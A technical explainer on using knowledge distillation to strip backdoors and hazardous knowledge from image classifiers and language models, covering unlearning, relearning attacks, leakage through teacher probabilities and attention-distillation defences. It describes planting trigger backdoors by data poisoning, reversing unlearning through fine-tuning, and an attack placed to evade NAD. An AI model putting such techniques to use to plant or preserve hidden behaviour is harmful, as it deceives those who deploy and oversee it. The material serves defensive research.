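# Distilling a model on restricted data to remove backdoors and hazardous knowledge

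## What does it mean to distil a model on restricted data?

Knowledge distillation is a machine-learning technique that trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make models cheaper to run. A large neural network, or a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, can be accurate but too slow for everyday use. A small network that learns to reproduce those outputs often does better than it would with ordinary training. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its name. In its speech-recognition experiment, a single student kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging ten models. Developers of language models, which write text by predicting the next word, now use distillation routinely. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues,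 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 among recent examples.

The student learns from examples of what the teacher does. The developer chooses those examples, which may come from the teacher's own training data or from somewhere else. The student need not start from a copy of the teacher's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts), so if the examples never show a behaviour, the student may not acquire it. This is a drawback when the developer wants a faithful copy, but it can be used to leave out unwanted behaviour. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers in which an attacker has planted a hidden behaviour, and on language models with hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or computer attacks.

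### How the student copies the teacher

An image classifier computes a score, the logit, for each class it can recognise. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order.

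Suppose the teacher has three classes and receives a photograph of a car. (The classes follow an example from Hinton and colleagues, who used a BMW, a garbage truck and a carrot. The numbers are invented.)

| | Car | Lorry | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 6 | 3 | −1 |
| Probabilities at T = 1 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.09% |
| Probabilities at T = 4 | 60.7% | 28.7% | 10.6% |

An ordinary training label for this photograph is just the word "car". Suppose one student has the same logits as the teacher, while another has the lorry and carrot logits swapped, with 6 for car, −1 for lorry and 3 for carrot. Both give the car a probability of 95.2%, so the usual training loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right class, is 0.049 for both. The label doesn't distinguish between them, even though the second student treats a car as more like a carrot than like a lorry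 and will probably do badly on a pickup truck.

Distillation compares the whole distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree exactly, as they do for the student with the teacher's own logits. It grows when the teacher gives something a good deal of probability and the student gives it little. For the student with the swap, the lorry term is 0.0474 × ln(0.0474 / 0.00087), or about 0.19. The carrot term reduces the total slightly to 0.186, so the training loss now differs between the two students.

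A higher temperature makes the mistake count for more. The softened probabilities produce smaller corrections to the weights, by a factor of about $1/T^2$, so Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by $T^2$ to compensate. At a temperature of 4 the swapped student's divergence is 0.181, and after this weighting 2.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the complete loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(T)} \parallel q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

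where the last term is the ordinary loss on the true label $y$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between imitating the teacher and getting the label right. Some papers write the first term as a cross-entropy instead. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that this changes nothing for the student: the cross-entropy equals the divergence plus the teacher's entropy, and the entropy is a constant as long as the teacher stays fixed.

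The label term is optional. The distillation data, meaning the inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher, can be entirely unlabelled because the teacher's outputs serve as the targets. A developer can therefore choose the inputs to suit a purpose.

Hinton and colleagues also point out that when a classifier is nearly always right, much of what it has learned lies in the ratios between very small probabilities. For example, it may give one handwritten 2 a higher probability of being a 3 than a 7, and do the reverse for another. A student trained on these probabilities can therefore learn a lot from few examples. This also calls for caution, because a developer who finds nothing wrong with the teacher's top answers has checked only a small part of what the student will learn from.

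### Whole distributions, or only text

For a language model, the classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the text so far and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, then repeats this at the next position. In logit distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's whole distribution at each position. In sequence distillation, the teacher writes text, and the student trains on it as it would on human-written text.

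The distinction goes back to machine translation. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) trained a small student on one high-scoring translation of each training sentence, produced by a larger teacher. Between German and English, the teacher gave that translation only 1.3% of its probability on average. The vocabulary in the larger experiment had 50,000 words, so the full distribution would have supplied 50,000 probabilities at every position where the text supplied one word. Even so, the best student translated nearly as well as its teacher and ran ten times faster.

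A student could in principle recover the teacher's distribution from text alone if it had unlimited samples. With a realistic number, an output to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million probability will most likely never appear, even though the teacher computes a logit for it on every forward pass.

The choice often depends on access. Companies that sell a model through an interface usually return only text, and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning on the teacher's responses as the standard approach in that case. (Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small amount of data.) A developer who distils a model to remove something normally owns the teacher, so can use either kind.

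### Backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built one into a classifier of American street signs by poisoning its training data, which means adding examples with labels they chose. The classifier then identified a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed limit sign. It lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to reject it. In a language model, the trigger can be a word in the prompt. Mansurov and colleagues trained models to refuse any request that contained a string such as "BadMagic" and to answer normally without it.

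The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, pairs it with accuracy on clean inputs, because a defence that ruins the model will usually lower the attack success rate too. A successful defence doesn't have to bring the rate to zero, since a model without a backdoor also makes mistakes on triggered inputs. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), classifiers that had learned only from clean labels classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats and 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer. A leftover rate of 5% would therefore be within ordinary error for dogs and cats, but clear evidence of a surviving backdoor for trucks and deer.

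### Unlearning, and whether it lasts

A language model picks up hazardous knowledge from the enormous amount of text it first trains on, whereas someone has to plant a backdoor. Unlearning is further training that makes a model stop showing a chosen capability while keeping the rest. The developer collects a forget set of examples of the capability to remove and a retain set of examples of what should stay. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used Korean text, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, as the forget set and English text as the retain set. One of the simplest methods, gradient difference, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the forget set worse and the retain set no worse than before.

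After unlearning, the model does badly on questions about the forget set, but the knowledge may still be in its weights. If a little training brings the capability back, unlearning only suppressed it. Removal means that the model would have to learn the capability again almost from scratch. Researchers distinguish the two with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on forget-set data and measure how fast the capability returns.

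A weakness of this test is that fine-tuning can also teach a model the capability from scratch. Any model will eventually learn Korean from enough Korean text, so the speed of relearning means little without a comparison. Lee and colleagues compare the unlearned model with an oracle model, one trained from the start without the unwanted data. If the unlearned model relearns no faster than the oracle, little of the capability can have remained for the attack to use.

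Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested unlearning on facts that a model cannot work out from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. After unlearning all the facts, they fine-tuned the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Knowing when a treaty was signed doesn't help a model date an unrelated election, so any accuracy recovered on the 157 must have come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in the original training, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning, whichever unlearning method they had used. Their definition of removal is strict. If a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, unlearning has removed that fact only if the resulting weights contain no information about whether the training data gave 1948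 or 1949. In symbols, $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning and $Y$ is the answer.

Removal matters most for open-weight models, because once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them and nobody can recall the copies. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Suppression does little to stop such users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites attacks that defeated leading unlearning methods with as few as ten unrelated training examples.

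### The three things a developer can restrict

Suppose a trainee cook learns by copying the head cook. The restaurant's owner never wants the trainee to make the house peanut sauce, and can try to prevent it in three ways.

A developer can restrict the inputs used for distillation. For an image classifier, this means using only photographs without the trigger, and for a language model, it means leaving out prompts about a subject such as virology. The developer usually doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, but triggers are rare, so ordinary photographs from a trusted source most likely won't contain it. Inputs are harder to control with a language model, because the input at each position includes all the text written so far. In on-policy distillation, the subject of Song and Zheng's survey, the student writes that text with guidance from the teacher, so a developer who picks only harmless prompts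 still gives up some control over the inputs.

The developer can instead restrict the teacher's answers, as if the trainee worked every shift but the head cook had to serve tomato sauce whenever a customer asked for peanut. The student can then be trained on inputs from the area that worries the developer, because the teacher's responses to them no longer show the unwanted behaviour. One way to do this is to unlearn the capability in the teacher before distilling. Training the student on sampled text instead of the teacher's whole output distribution also restricts the answers, though less selectively.

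Finally, the owner can choose whom to hire. Unlike a novice, a cook from a sister restaurant may have made the sauce for years, and may copy the head cook faithfully for months yet still remember the recipe when a customer insists. The equivalent choice in distillation is whether the student starts from a copy of a trained model's weights or from fresh, random ones. Lee and colleagues trained one student of each kind to imitate the same oracle model, and both came to match it almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned the two on the forget set, the student that had started from a model with the capability relearned it much faster. The drawback of fresh weights is that the student has to learn everything else from the beginning as well.

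Actual methods mix these choices. Attention distillation, a repair for backdoored image classifiers, restricts the inputs to a small set of clean images but starts the student from the backdoored weights. Unlearn-and-Distill, which Lee and colleagues propose for language models, leaves the inputs broad and restricts the other two by using a teacher that has gone through unlearning and a student that starts from fresh weights.

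## Does leaving a behaviour out of the data keep it out of the student?

The easiest way to restrict distillation is to keep the teacher as it is, delete every example of the unwanted behaviour from the distillation data and train the student on what remains. Hinton and colleagues did this with handwritten digits in 2015 to see how well distillation works. Their student learned to recognise a digit they had left out of its training data.

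### The missing 3

The experiment used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each and misclassified 67 test images. A smaller network, with 800 units per layer, misclassified 146 after ordinary training but only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20.

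Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the distillation data. The student trained on the remaining digits misclassified 206 test images, including 133 of the 1,010 threes. It still classified 87% of the threes correctly.

Most of the student's mistakes came from a bias for 3 that was too low. The bias is a constant that a classifier's last layer adds to a class's logit, whatever the image shows. A low probability for 3 was correct on nearly every image in the distillation data, so training lowered the bias too far. Hinton and colleagues raised it by 3.5, which multiplies the odds of a 3 against any other digit by about 33. The student then misclassified only 14 of the 3s, getting 98.6% right, but its mistakes on the other digits rose from 73 to 95.

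The bias value of 3.5 was chosen because it gave the best score on the test set, which contains labelled 3s, so the original result could depend on that tuning. An informal re-run, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit "3"*, instead raised the bias until the student's average probability for a 3 matched the share of 3s in the full training set, about 10%. That student recognised 91.9% of the 3s before the correction and 97.8% after it, close to its teacher's 97.4%. This was a single run, but it suggests that the original result doesn't depend on tuning against the test set.

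The correction changes one number out of about 1.3 million in the student. If a developer had left out the 3s to make the student unable to read them, the omission would have suppressed that ability only very weakly.

Hinton and colleagues also tried a much harsher restriction, with only 7s and 8s in the distillation data. The student misclassified 47.3% of the test images. A student that could recognise only 7s and 8s would have misclassified about 80%, because those digits make up only about a fifth of the test set. Lowering the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6 reduced the error rate to 13.2%. Even if all the remaining errors were on the eight missing digits, the student still recognised more than 80% of the test images of those digits.

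### How the other digits describe a 3

The probability that the teacher gives to a 3 depends on the shape of the digit in each image. *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean on the same work, shows one handwritten 2 that resembles a 0, 3, 7 and 8, and another that resembles little besides a 1. To reproduce these probabilities for thousands of 2s, 5s and 8s, the student has to learn which curves make a 3 more probable. A real 3 has more of those curves than any 2 does, so the same calculation gives it a high probability.

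These probabilities are tiny, and without a high temperature the student could ignore them at almost no cost. Raising the temperature to $T$ takes the $T$-th root of the ratio between any two probabilities:

$$\frac{p_3^{(T)}}{p_2^{(T)}} = \left(\frac{p_3}{p_2}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a teacher gives an image of a 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. At a temperature of 1, both are practically zero. At a temperature of 20, the 3 gets half the probability of the 2, and the 7 gets about a third of it, so the student has to match two large and clearly different numbers.

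### How a harmless sentence can give away a filtered fact

Facts could leak in the same way, although one might expect them to be easier to keep apart than digits, which look alike. Addie Foote, who worked on unlearning with Lee and colleagues, has given the example of a company with data centres in two places. The developer wants the student not to know about one of them, so they delete every sentence that mentions that location but keep a harmless sentence about the other.

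Suppose the company is Acme, the harmless location is Leeds and the location to hide is Cork. The retained sentence is "Acme's data centre is in Leeds". The table shows invented probabilities for the word after "in", first for the teacher and then for a student that has received no information about Cork.

| | Leeds | Cork | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Student without the fact | 94% | 0.1% | 5.9% |

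Ordinary training on this sentence would be safe because it favours the student without the fact, which has learned only about Leeds. That student's loss is 0.06, compared with 0.60 for a student with the teacher's probabilities.

Logit distillation favours the student with the teacher's probabilities, because its divergence from the teacher is zero. The divergence is 2.09 for the student without the fact, almost entirely because of Cork. Training on this harmless sentence will therefore raise the student's probability for Cork towards 40%, even though the word "Cork" does not appear in the text. A developer who checks the teacher's most likely answer will find only Leeds.

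If the teacher wrote the sentence endings, as in sequence distillation, "Cork" would appear in about 40% of them and a text filter could catch it. In logit distillation, the filter has to cover the teacher's probabilities too. *Beyond Owls* (2026), a study of how skills pass from teacher to student, takes the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens, deletes those its text filter would reject, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. Deleting "Cork" from the example would leave "Leeds" with 92%.

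This filtering only works if the developer can recognise the forbidden answer as a token, which is easy for a place name. But a skill may affect the balance between many ordinary words, each of which would pass the filter. In *Beyond Owls*, students still acquired some of the teacher's skill from probabilities filtered this way.

### Informal tests with stories and languages

Foote and the other unlearning researchers have described a few preliminary tests of these ideas. They gave no accuracy figures, so the results are suggestive at best.

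In one pair of tests, the teacher kept the unwanted capability and the researchers removed the forget set from the distillation data. This failed with TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. The student did well on the forget set right after distillation, without a relearning attack. Removing the data worked when English was the retain set and Korean was the forget set.

Foote's explanation is that the two story sets had very similar contexts, while Korean and English text have little in common. *Gradient Routing* (2024), an earlier paper that also used TinyStories for unlearning, illustrates how similar such stories can be. Its forget set consisted of stories about trees. In one, a storm breaks a cherry tree that a town loves, and a kind man mends it with wood and rope. Apart from the tree, the story is much like the others in the collection.

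The paper also compares two prompts that share their first seven words, "Once upon a time, there was a big oak tree" and "Once upon a time, there was a kind girl named Lily". After those seven words, a teacher trained on tree stories gives some probability to both "big" and "kind". A student that matches these probabilities learns a little about how tree stories begin, even though Lily's story has no tree in it. English sentences have few points where a student could learn Korean this way, because a Korean word is hardly ever a plausible next word.

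In another test, the researchers changed the teacher. They used unlearning to remove a small teacher's ability to tell stories about trees, then distilled its logits into a small student. The student was vulnerable to a relearning attack, and the researchers say it wouldn't have been if they had filtered the stories out of the original training data. The test shows that a teacher can appear to have lost a skill and still pass on enough for a student to relearn it quickly. It doesn't show that leaving out inputs fails, because the restriction was on the teacher's answers.

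The unlearning may have been too weak. Lee and colleagues found something similar in their published arithmetic experiments, which aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) did worst of the three unlearning methods they tried, and the student distilled from the RMU-treated teacher was the easiest to retrain.

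Unlearning may also fail to prevent leaks through harmless text. RMU trains the model to produce misdirected internal activations on the forget set while keeping its activations on the retain set close to the original. If it did both perfectly and treated the sentence about Leeds as harmless, the teacher would still give Cork 40%, and would leak as much through that sentence as a teacher that had never gone through unlearning. Foote suspects that unlearning also causes small changes on harmless text and that these changes matter, but the group hadn't tested this.

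### When omission should work

Foote predicts that omission will work better the more the contexts of the forget and retain sets differ. More specifically, the results suggest that omission works to the extent that the teacher's answers on the remaining inputs do not depend on the omitted skill.

To see why, imagine two teachers, one with the skill and one without it. If they give the same probabilities on every input in the distillation data, a student with fresh weights receives exactly the same training from either. It can't acquire the skill from one and not from the other. Anything the student learns about the skill from the data has to come from inputs where the two teachers differ. The average difference over the distillation data $D$ is

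$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{with}}(x) \parallel p_{\text{without}}(x)\big)$$

If the teacher also knows Korean, $\Delta$ should be close to zero on English text. If the second row of the table represents the teacher without the skill, the difference at the last word of the sentence about Acme is 2.09.

However, a small $\Delta$ doesn't guarantee safety. At a temperature of 1, a one-in-a-million probability adds almost nothing to $\Delta$, but a student learned to recognise 3s from probabilities of that size once a higher temperature had enlarged them. Developers also can't normally calculate $\Delta$, because that requires an oracle model, and anyone who had one could distil from it directly.

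A large difference also does not guarantee that the student will learn the skill. The student may have too few examples to work out what the teacher's probabilities imply, or the temperature may be too low for those probabilities to matter.

### Separating the inputs from the answers

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) ran the closest test of this condition in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. They gave the teacher random inputs with randomly assigned classes, so it had no pattern to discover and could only memorise. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of these inputs and tested them on the rest. A student that did better than chance on the rest must have obtained the information from the teacher's probabilities for the inputs it was trained on.

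In the most relevant experiment, Behrens and Zdeborová trained a student on 70% of the teacher's data, with 100 classes and a temperature of 20. They first deleted every example of one class, much as Hinton and colleagues had deleted the 3s, and the student's accuracy on that class stayed high. They then restored the examples but set that class's probability to zero in the teacher's answers for all other examples. Accuracy on the class dropped sharply, while accuracy on the other classes stayed almost normal. The teacher's answers to other inputs evidently mattered more than the examples of the class itself.

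Setting a class's probability to zero withholds information about that class, but it also trains the student to assign the class no probability on most inputs. Some of the drop in this comparison may therefore come from suppression rather than from missing information.

Behrens and Zdeborová also explain how a student can recover random labels, using a case that can be solved exactly. A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a single logit, $z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, whose sign determines the class. Each logit gives the student one linear equation for the teacher's weights, and the student can solve for all the weights once it has as many independent equations as there are weights. It can then compute the teacher's answer to every other input.

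In the example, there are 1,600 weights and the student receives 80% of the teacher's data. Once the teacher has memorised 2,000 examples, the student should therefore have 1,600 equations, enough to determine the weights. In the experiment, students reached 99% accuracy on the missing fifth at about that point. The teacher could memorise about 3,100 random labels before it started making mistakes, so between 2,000 and 3,100 examples, withholding a fifth of the data protected almost nothing. An ordinary label would have revealed only the sign of the logit, which constrains the weights much less.

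Leakage was less complete in larger networks. Behrens and Zdeborová fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on 6,000 short sequences of random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random classes. Students that trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the remaining sequences, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Temperature had a strong effect in these experiments. In a separate task, addition modulo 113, a student trained at a temperature of 0.1 performed the same whichever teacher it had. At that temperature the teacher's answers are almost ordinary labels, so they can leak little, but there is also not much reason to distil from them. All of these experiments used artificial data, and the teacher and student usually had the same architecture. Behrens and Zdeborová say it is unclear how far the results carry over to deeper networks.

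Many developers keep only the teacher's largest probabilities to save storage, and this might also block some leakage. In the experiments with 100 classes, setting even the smallest probability in each answer to zero did serious damage to students that would otherwise have copied the teacher completely.

Results from Mansurov and colleagues suggest that leaving a behaviour out of the data does not reliably keep it out of the student. They distilled their backdoored language models using 3,000 ordinary prompts and only the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at each position, at a temperature of 1. On average, the students refused 31% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 2% before distillation. Students trained on the teacher's written answers to the same prompts refused 1%. Most of these figures come from single training runs, but the two methods used the same prompts and differed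 only in how much of the teacher's answer reached the student.

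## How does attention distillation erase a backdoor?

Attention distillation is meant to remove a backdoor that the student model already has, whereas the student models in Mansurov and colleagues' work picked one up from their teachers. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) consider a defender who has a classifier from an untrusted party and a small set of clean images, about 5% of the amount used to train it.

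The obvious repair is to fine-tune the classifier on the clean images with their correct labels. This often weakens a backdoor without removing it. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses the fine-tuned network as a teacher rather than as the finished product:

1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on the clean images. This copy is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from then on.
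2. Take the original backdoored network as the student. Train it on the same images, both to label them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps.

An attention map shows how strongly a layer of an image network responds at each position in the image. It is unrelated to the attention mechanism of language models.

### From activations to a loss

A layer of an image network has many channels. Each channel responds to some visual feature and produces a grid of numbers, its activations, for the places where it finds that feature. NAD squares the activations and adds them up across the channels, which leaves a single grid:

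$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

Here $F_i$ is the grid of channel $i$, and $C$ is the number of channels. Squaring gives the strongest responses more weight.

Suppose a layer has two channels and only four positions. The table shows invented activations for one clean photograph.

| Position | Student's channels | Student's map | Teacher's channels | Teacher's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 0 | 1 | 2, 0 | 4 |
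| Top right | 1, −1 | 2 | 1, −1 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0, 2 | 4 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The loss for layer $l$ divides each map by its length and takes the distance between the results, with $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the student:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NAD}}^{l} = \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Both maps in the example have length $\sqrt{1+4+4+16} = 5$. Dividing by this length gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8) for the student and (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for the teacher, so the loss is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2}$, or about 0.85. The loss falls if the student responds more at the top left and less at the bottom right.

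The total loss adds these distances to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NAD}}^{l}$$

$K$ is the number of places in the network where NAD compares maps, and $\beta$ sets how much the maps count compared with the labels.

The map doesn't record which channel produced a response, so swapping the two channels in the example would leave both maps unchanged. When Li and colleagues made the student match the raw activations of every channel instead, the attack success rate of a BadNets backdoor stayed at 98.44%, but it fell to 3.81% with attention maps. Their explanation is that the trigger's effect is scattered over many channels that clean images hardly activate, so comparing channels one by one reveals little to correct, while the summed map combines these channels with the ordinary ones.

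They also claim that a backdoor channel receives a correction through the attention map even when clean images don't activate it. That can't be right if the channel's activation $F$ is exactly zero, because the derivative of $F^2$ is $2F$, which is then also zero. A channel that responds weakly to clean images gets only a weak correction.

### The original experiments

Li and colleagues tested NAD on a small WideResNet, an image classifier whose layers come in three groups, and compared the maps after each group. Five of their six attacks used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the sixth used GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs. Poisoned images made up 5% to 10% of the training data.

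The table compares NAD with three other repairs that used the same 5% of clean data, giving the attack success rate, in per cent, before and after each repair. The first is plain fine-tuning. The second, fine-pruning, deletes the channels that respond least to clean images and then fine-tunes what is left. The third, mode connectivity repair, trains a continuous path of networks between two endpoints and picks a network from that path. Here, both endpoints were the backdoored network.

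| Attack | Trigger | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Mode connectivity repair | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small checkerboard | 100 | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.65 | 4.77 |
| Trojan | Small square computed from the network | 100 | 71.76 | 41.00 | 41.25 | 19.63 |
| Blend | Faint noise over the whole image | 99.97 | 36.60 | 93.62 | 64.33 | 4.04 |
| Clean-label | Small grid on correctly labelled images | 99.21 | 75.08 | 29.88 | 32.95 | 9.18 |
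| SIG | Faint stripes | 99.91 | 9.18 | 74.26 | 1.62 | 2.52 |
| Refool | Reflection, as if in a window | 95.16 | 14.38 | 63.49 | 8.76 | 3.18 |
| Average | | 99.04 | 37.36 | 67.00 | 25.59 | 7.22 |

NAD also reduced accuracy on clean images the least, by 2.66 percentage points on average. It did worst against the Trojan attack, where the model still gave about one in five triggered images the attacker's label. NAD worked much better with more clean data. With 1% instead of 5%, the average attack success rate after NAD was 35.93%, and with 20% it was almost zero.

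Fine-pruning may look worse here than it would elsewhere. Li and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, which has just 64 channels in this network. They suspect the same channels served both the backdoor and ordinary classification.

They also tried an attack designed to get around NAD. Objects in CIFAR-10 photographs are mostly in the middle, so a trigger placed there barely shifts the attention map. With the brightest version of this trigger, the attack still succeeded 90.77% of the time after fine-tuning and 5.83% of the time after NAD. This is a mild test because the attacker changes only the trigger's position and brightness. A more determined attacker could train the network so that its attention maps look normal.

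### Why a teacher with part of the backdoor can help

Fine-tuning alone left 37.36% of the attacks working, so NAD's teachers presumably retained much of their backdoors. Yet only 7.22% of the attacks worked on their students.

Attention distillation erases the backdoor partly because all the training images are clean, so the student doesn't have to copy the teacher's response to the trigger. Li and colleagues add that fine-tuning has already weakened that response and strengthened the teacher's ordinary responses, and that the student learns this change from the squared maps.

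Tests with other teachers partly support this. An untreated backdoored network was nearly useless as a teacher, even for an already fine-tuned student. A network trained from scratch on the 5% of clean data worked well, and better than the usual teacher against the Trojan attack, but the student lost much more accuracy than with the usual teacher. In a separate BadNets test, scratch-trained teachers of five sizes classified only 61% to 65% of clean images correctly. They still brought the student's attack success rate below 5%, but its accuracy fell from 85.65% to between 74.53% and 79.07%.

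The attack success rate also dropped sharply when teacher and student were both fine-tuned networks, although their attention maps must have been very similar to begin with. Copying better maps therefore can't fully explain how attention distillation erases a backdoor.

The course of training suggests that the attention loss may simply damage the whole network, after which the clean images repair the ordinary behaviour and leave the backdoor broken. In one run against BadNets, the student's accuracy fell from 85.86% to 47.25% after a single pass through the clean images, and its attack success rate fell to 1.36%. After five passes, accuracy had recovered to 81.55%, while the attack success rate was still only 4.21%. This explanation is a conjecture, and comparing the student with others whose weights were randomly damaged would help to test it.

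The improvement doesn't necessarily last. When Li and colleagues continued training for 20 passes, the student began to overfit to its partly cleaned teacher. They recommend stopping when accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves, at around the fifth pass. Repeating the procedure with the cleaned student didn't reduce the attack success rate further, and in some cases raised it by about two points.

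### Choosing the weight without knowing the attack

For their main results, Li and colleagues set the loss weight $\beta$ separately for each attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack they face can't do this, so NAD would probably do worse in practice than the average of 7.22%.

The paper proposes a rule that needs only clean images, which is to raise $\beta$ until accuracy drops below an acceptable level. A larger $\beta$ erases more of the backdoor, but at 50,000 the network lost more than half its accuracy. However, the same loss of accuracy can accompany very different amounts of remaining backdoor. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), which introduced a competing defence, reports results from a search over $\beta$ on images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Each cell in this table gives the accuracy on clean images, then the attack success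 rate, both in per cent. WaNet is an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image.

| Loss weight | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 80.0 / 24.7 | 80.0 / 88.3 | 79.7 / 76.1 |
| 7,000 | 76.9 / 17.0 | 74.9 / 15.1 | 77.6 / 61.5 |
| 10,000 | 67.6 / 2.5 | 53.8 / 3.0 | 74.9 / 28.6 |

At a weight of 5,000, accuracy would be about 80% in all three cases, so a defender could not tell from it that one backdoor worked on a quarter of triggered images and another on nearly nine in ten. A defender who accepted 75% accuracy would stop at a weight of 7,000 for Blended and 10,000 for WaNet, and the WaNet backdoor would still work almost twice as often as the Blended one.

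The right weight also varies widely between kinds of model. *TimeGuard* (2026), a study of backdoors in time-series forecasting models, used NAD as a baseline and tried weights from 0.1 to 1,000 times its defaults.

Another of Li and colleagues' tests suggests how much the results vary by chance. They compared attention maps that sum the activations with maps that average them. The two differ only by the factor $1/C$, which cancels when the loss divides each map by its length, so the two methods should be equivalent. But when the activations weren't squared, the attack still succeeded 6.89% of the time with the sum and 12.28% with the mean. The most likely explanation is variation between training runs, which would make differences of a few points on a single attack hard to interpret.

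### Attention Relation Graph Distillation

NAD compares each of the student's maps only with the teacher's map from the same depth. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that this ignores how a network's maps relate to one another. Their method, ARGD, keeps a loss like NAD's and adds two more.

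The first addition is the edge loss. For each network, ARGD resizes the maps and measures the distance $E^{ij}$ between every pair of them. It then penalises the student when its distances differ from the teacher's. A network with three maps has three such pairs, so

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{edge}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i<j}\left(E_T^{ij} - E_S^{ij}\right)^2$$

The embedding loss compares every map of the student with every map of the teacher, including pairs from different depths. It weights each pair by a similarity score that ARGD learns during distillation.

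Xia and colleagues used the same six attacks, the same type of network and 5% clean data. Their abstract reports "up to 94.85% reduction" in attack success compared with NAD. This is the relative difference on the Blend attack, where NAD left a success rate of 2.33% and ARGD left 0.12%. On average, NAD left 5.70% and ARGD left 2.41%, and ARGD's accuracy was 1.3 points higher. Most of the gain came from the edge loss, which on its own brought the average down to 3.03%. With only 1% clean data, the accuracy gap was much larger, with ARGD at 76.57% and NAD at 64.06%.

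More surprisingly, plain fine-tuning left 6.29%, so NAD improved on it by just 0.6 points, compared with 30 points in the original experiments. If fine-tuning alone removes nearly all of the backdoor's effect, neither kind of distillation can add much. The two papers' results may differ because Xia and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data for five of the six attacks, at least twice as much as Li and colleagues had.

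### Fewer poisoned images make a backdoor harder to remove

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned classifiers backdoored by four different attacks and found that the backdoors were harder to remove when the attacker had poisoned fewer images. Fine-tuning worked well when 10% or 20% of the training images were poisoned, but at 0.5% and 1% it reduced the average attack success rate only from 89.94% to 74.36%.

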